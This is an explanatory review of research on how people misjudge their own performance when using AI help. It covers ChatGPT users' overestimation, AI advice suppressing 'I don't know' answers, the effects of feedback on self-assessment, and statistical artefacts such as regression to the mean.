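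*Harder Than You Think*, a 2021 paper by Fisher and Oppenheimer, reports eight experiments on when people fail to notice how much they rely on outside help. The 2,440 online participants did several kinds of mental task, including memory tasks. They judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it. That makes sense if people lose track of what they could have done alone, because a delay gives them time to try and choosing to ask for help reminds them that they needed it.

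ChatGPT users don't seem to have made this mistake. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, they estimated that ChatGPT helped them answer almost five more questions correctly, when the real gain was about 3.5. They also estimated that their score without ChatGPT would be about two questions lower than the score estimated by the people in the second study who worked alone.

When people copy an answer from a chat window, they may find it hard to forget where it came from. They could more easily mistake an AI's help for their own thinking if it completes their sentences as they type or highlights the important words in a document they are reading. There is a faint hint of this in the first study. The 31 people who described ChatGPT as a partner, with phrases such as "we did this", estimated 18.2 right answers on average, while the 145 who relied on it heavily estimated 16.8. Both groups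 got about 13. However, the group of 31 is small, and Fernandes and colleagues saw no clear effect of how people regarded ChatGPT.

None of these experiments compared the same AI help with and without explanations. Explanations could make it harder for people to tell their own work from the AI's, because someone who follows each step may feel that they would have thought of it themselves. To test this, researchers could give people the same help with or without explanations, ask them to estimate their scores both with and without the help, and then test them without it.

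### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer and say so are judging their own knowledge correctly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still say so when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers picked details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong.

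In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The next experiment also measured confidence. Some people in it earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
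| No AI | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, paid for accuracy | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, paid for accuracy | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Across the last three experiments, people who were not paid for accuracy got 27.5% right without AI and 9.2% with it, a third as many. Only one experiment measured confidence. In that experiment, confidence was two and a half times as high with AI as without it among people who were not paid for accuracy, and nearly twice as high among those who were.

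Unpaid people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated, with average confidence of about 30 and accuracy of 28%. Among those with AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by 66 points. Fewer "I don't know" responses can explain only a little of the rise in confidence. Even if everyone who declined to answer had reported zero confidence, the people without AI who answered would have averaged about 36 (29.6 ÷ 0.83), less than half the average confidence of people with AI. Most of the rise must have come from people feeling surer of the answers they gave.

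Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to reply. But people may have kept the same threshold and believed the AI. Under the payment rule, answering pays off for anyone who is more than 50% sure, so someone who is 74% sure should answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish a lower threshold from trust in the AI. A further study could compare people with and without AI who report the same confidence. If the threshold has fallen, those with AI should decline less often.

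Payment made people somewhat more careful. On average, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more questions right. In the next experiment, people with AI declined to answer 2% of questions, and reminding them of the payment before every question raised this to 8%. People without AI declined 41%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people declined questions about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

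The 66-point gap is a poor guide to how overconfident chatbot users usually are, because the researchers chose questions that a normally useful source gets wrong. A person who has found chatbots right about three quarters of the time would sensibly report a confidence of about 75, and would be badly wrong only on questions like these. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right. The experiment shows that people failed to notice when the AI was wrong, but Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

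People's reluctance to decline questions also can't account for most of the estimation gaps in studies of explanations, because those studies usually make participants answer every question. Marcoccia and colleagues varied access to the AI's answers and had asked the model to keep them brief, so their results don't show what a fuller explanation would do. It might make people even less willing to decline, or it might contain a detail that reveals the AI's mistake.

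### Estimates that nobody corrects

Most of the people who estimated their scores had not learned which answers were right. Without that feedback, a wrong estimate would probably persist, and the ChatGPT users' estimates hardly changed between the start of the test and the end. But the lack of feedback does not explain why people overestimate their scores in the first place.

People can rate their performance lower when they get no feedback, even if they are just as accurate. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019), 29 people decided which of two boxes contained more dots. Some tasks were easy and some hard, and on some the participants learned after each choice whether they had been right. Feedback made no difference to accuracy, which was 85% on the easy tasks and 67% on the hard ones, but participants rated their performance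 lower on tasks without feedback. When they picked the task that would decide their bonus, they chose a hard task with feedback over an easy one without it about 64% of the time, although they had been less accurate on the hard task.

People might just prefer to bet on a task they know more about. Rouault and colleagues think a real drop in self-assessment is more likely, and the lower ratings support this view because rating a task involved no bet.

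The direction probably depends on what the feedback would have been. These participants were right most of the time, so most of their feedback was positive. The estate agents got most of their prices wrong, so feedback would surely have lowered their estimates of their own accuracy. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* reports two experiments in which researchers gave people positive feedback more often in some blocks and negative feedback more often in others. People's estimates of their performance rose and fell with the feedback (a large standardised effect of 1.77), while their real performance stayed the same.

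When staff are trained to use an AI, ten practice cases with correct answers will bring their estimates closer to their real scores only if the cases are like the ones they will meet at work. If the AI happens to get all ten right, the practice could make them overconfident.

People can still judge their performance to some extent without feedback. The participants in the dot study rated the easy tasks above the hard ones, and *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* found that people made sensible overall estimates without feedback and without rating any single answer. But they don't seem to get better at it without feedback. In a second experiment by Rouault and colleagues, people improved at telling which of two tasks they had done better on as they received more feedback, while more trials without feedback did not help.

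None of this research on dots and similar tasks involved AI or explanations. People working with an AI can misjudge it as well as themselves, so feedback has more errors to correct. In the experiment that Koch describes, the AI's confidence still influenced people's own when they got immediate feedback, but less strongly. Participants in the fractions experiment also still made inaccurate estimates after getting feedback during practice.

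### Gaps that come from chance and the scale

Some of the pattern would appear even if everyone knew their own ability exactly. Suppose a large group of people each have a 75% chance of getting any of 20 questions right, know this, and estimate 15. Their real scores will still vary by luck. The lowest-scoring quarter will average about 12.5 and seem to overestimate themselves by 2.5 questions, while the highest-scoring quarter will average about 17.4 and seem to underestimate themselves by 2.4. This is regression to the mean, and it resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect even though everyone in the group is equally skilled.

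But luck can't change the average for the whole group, which is exactly right in this example. Regression to the mean may explain part of the difference between weak and strong ChatGPT users, but it doesn't explain why even the strongest guessed too high.

The limits of the scale can shift people's average estimate of their score. If someone gets 18 of 20 right and is equally likely to misjudge her score by four in either direction, she will guess either 14 or 20, since 22 is impossible. Her average guess is then 17, one below her real score. For people with very low scores, the lower limit can push the average up in the same way. Fernandes and colleagues allowed for the upper limit by modelling an estimate of 20 as possibly standing for a higher number. That limit would tend to lower ChatGPT users' estimates, so it can't explain why those estimates were too high.

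People who have little idea how they did may also guess near the middle, which would make their estimates too high on a hard test and too low on an easy one. This fits the results for the estate agents, whose task was very hard, and for the people who took the easier fractions test. It doesn't fit the results for the ChatGPT users, whose estimates were further from the middle than their real scores.

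ChatGPT users also overrated themselves relative to other people. Moore and Healy call this overplacement and distinguish it from overestimation, which is about one's own score. In the first ChatGPT study, participants thought on average that they had done better than 69% of the others, but the true average has to be about 50%. Luck can't produce that error either, because it moves some people up the ranking only by moving others down.

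Researchers can remove much of the effect of luck by using one set of questions to sort people and another to measure the gap between their estimated and real scores. For example, they could rank participants by their scores on the odd-numbered questions, then measure the gap on the even-numbered ones. Someone who was lucky on one half is no more likely than anyone else to be lucky on the other, so if the gap still differs between weak and strong performers, that difference is much more likely to be real.
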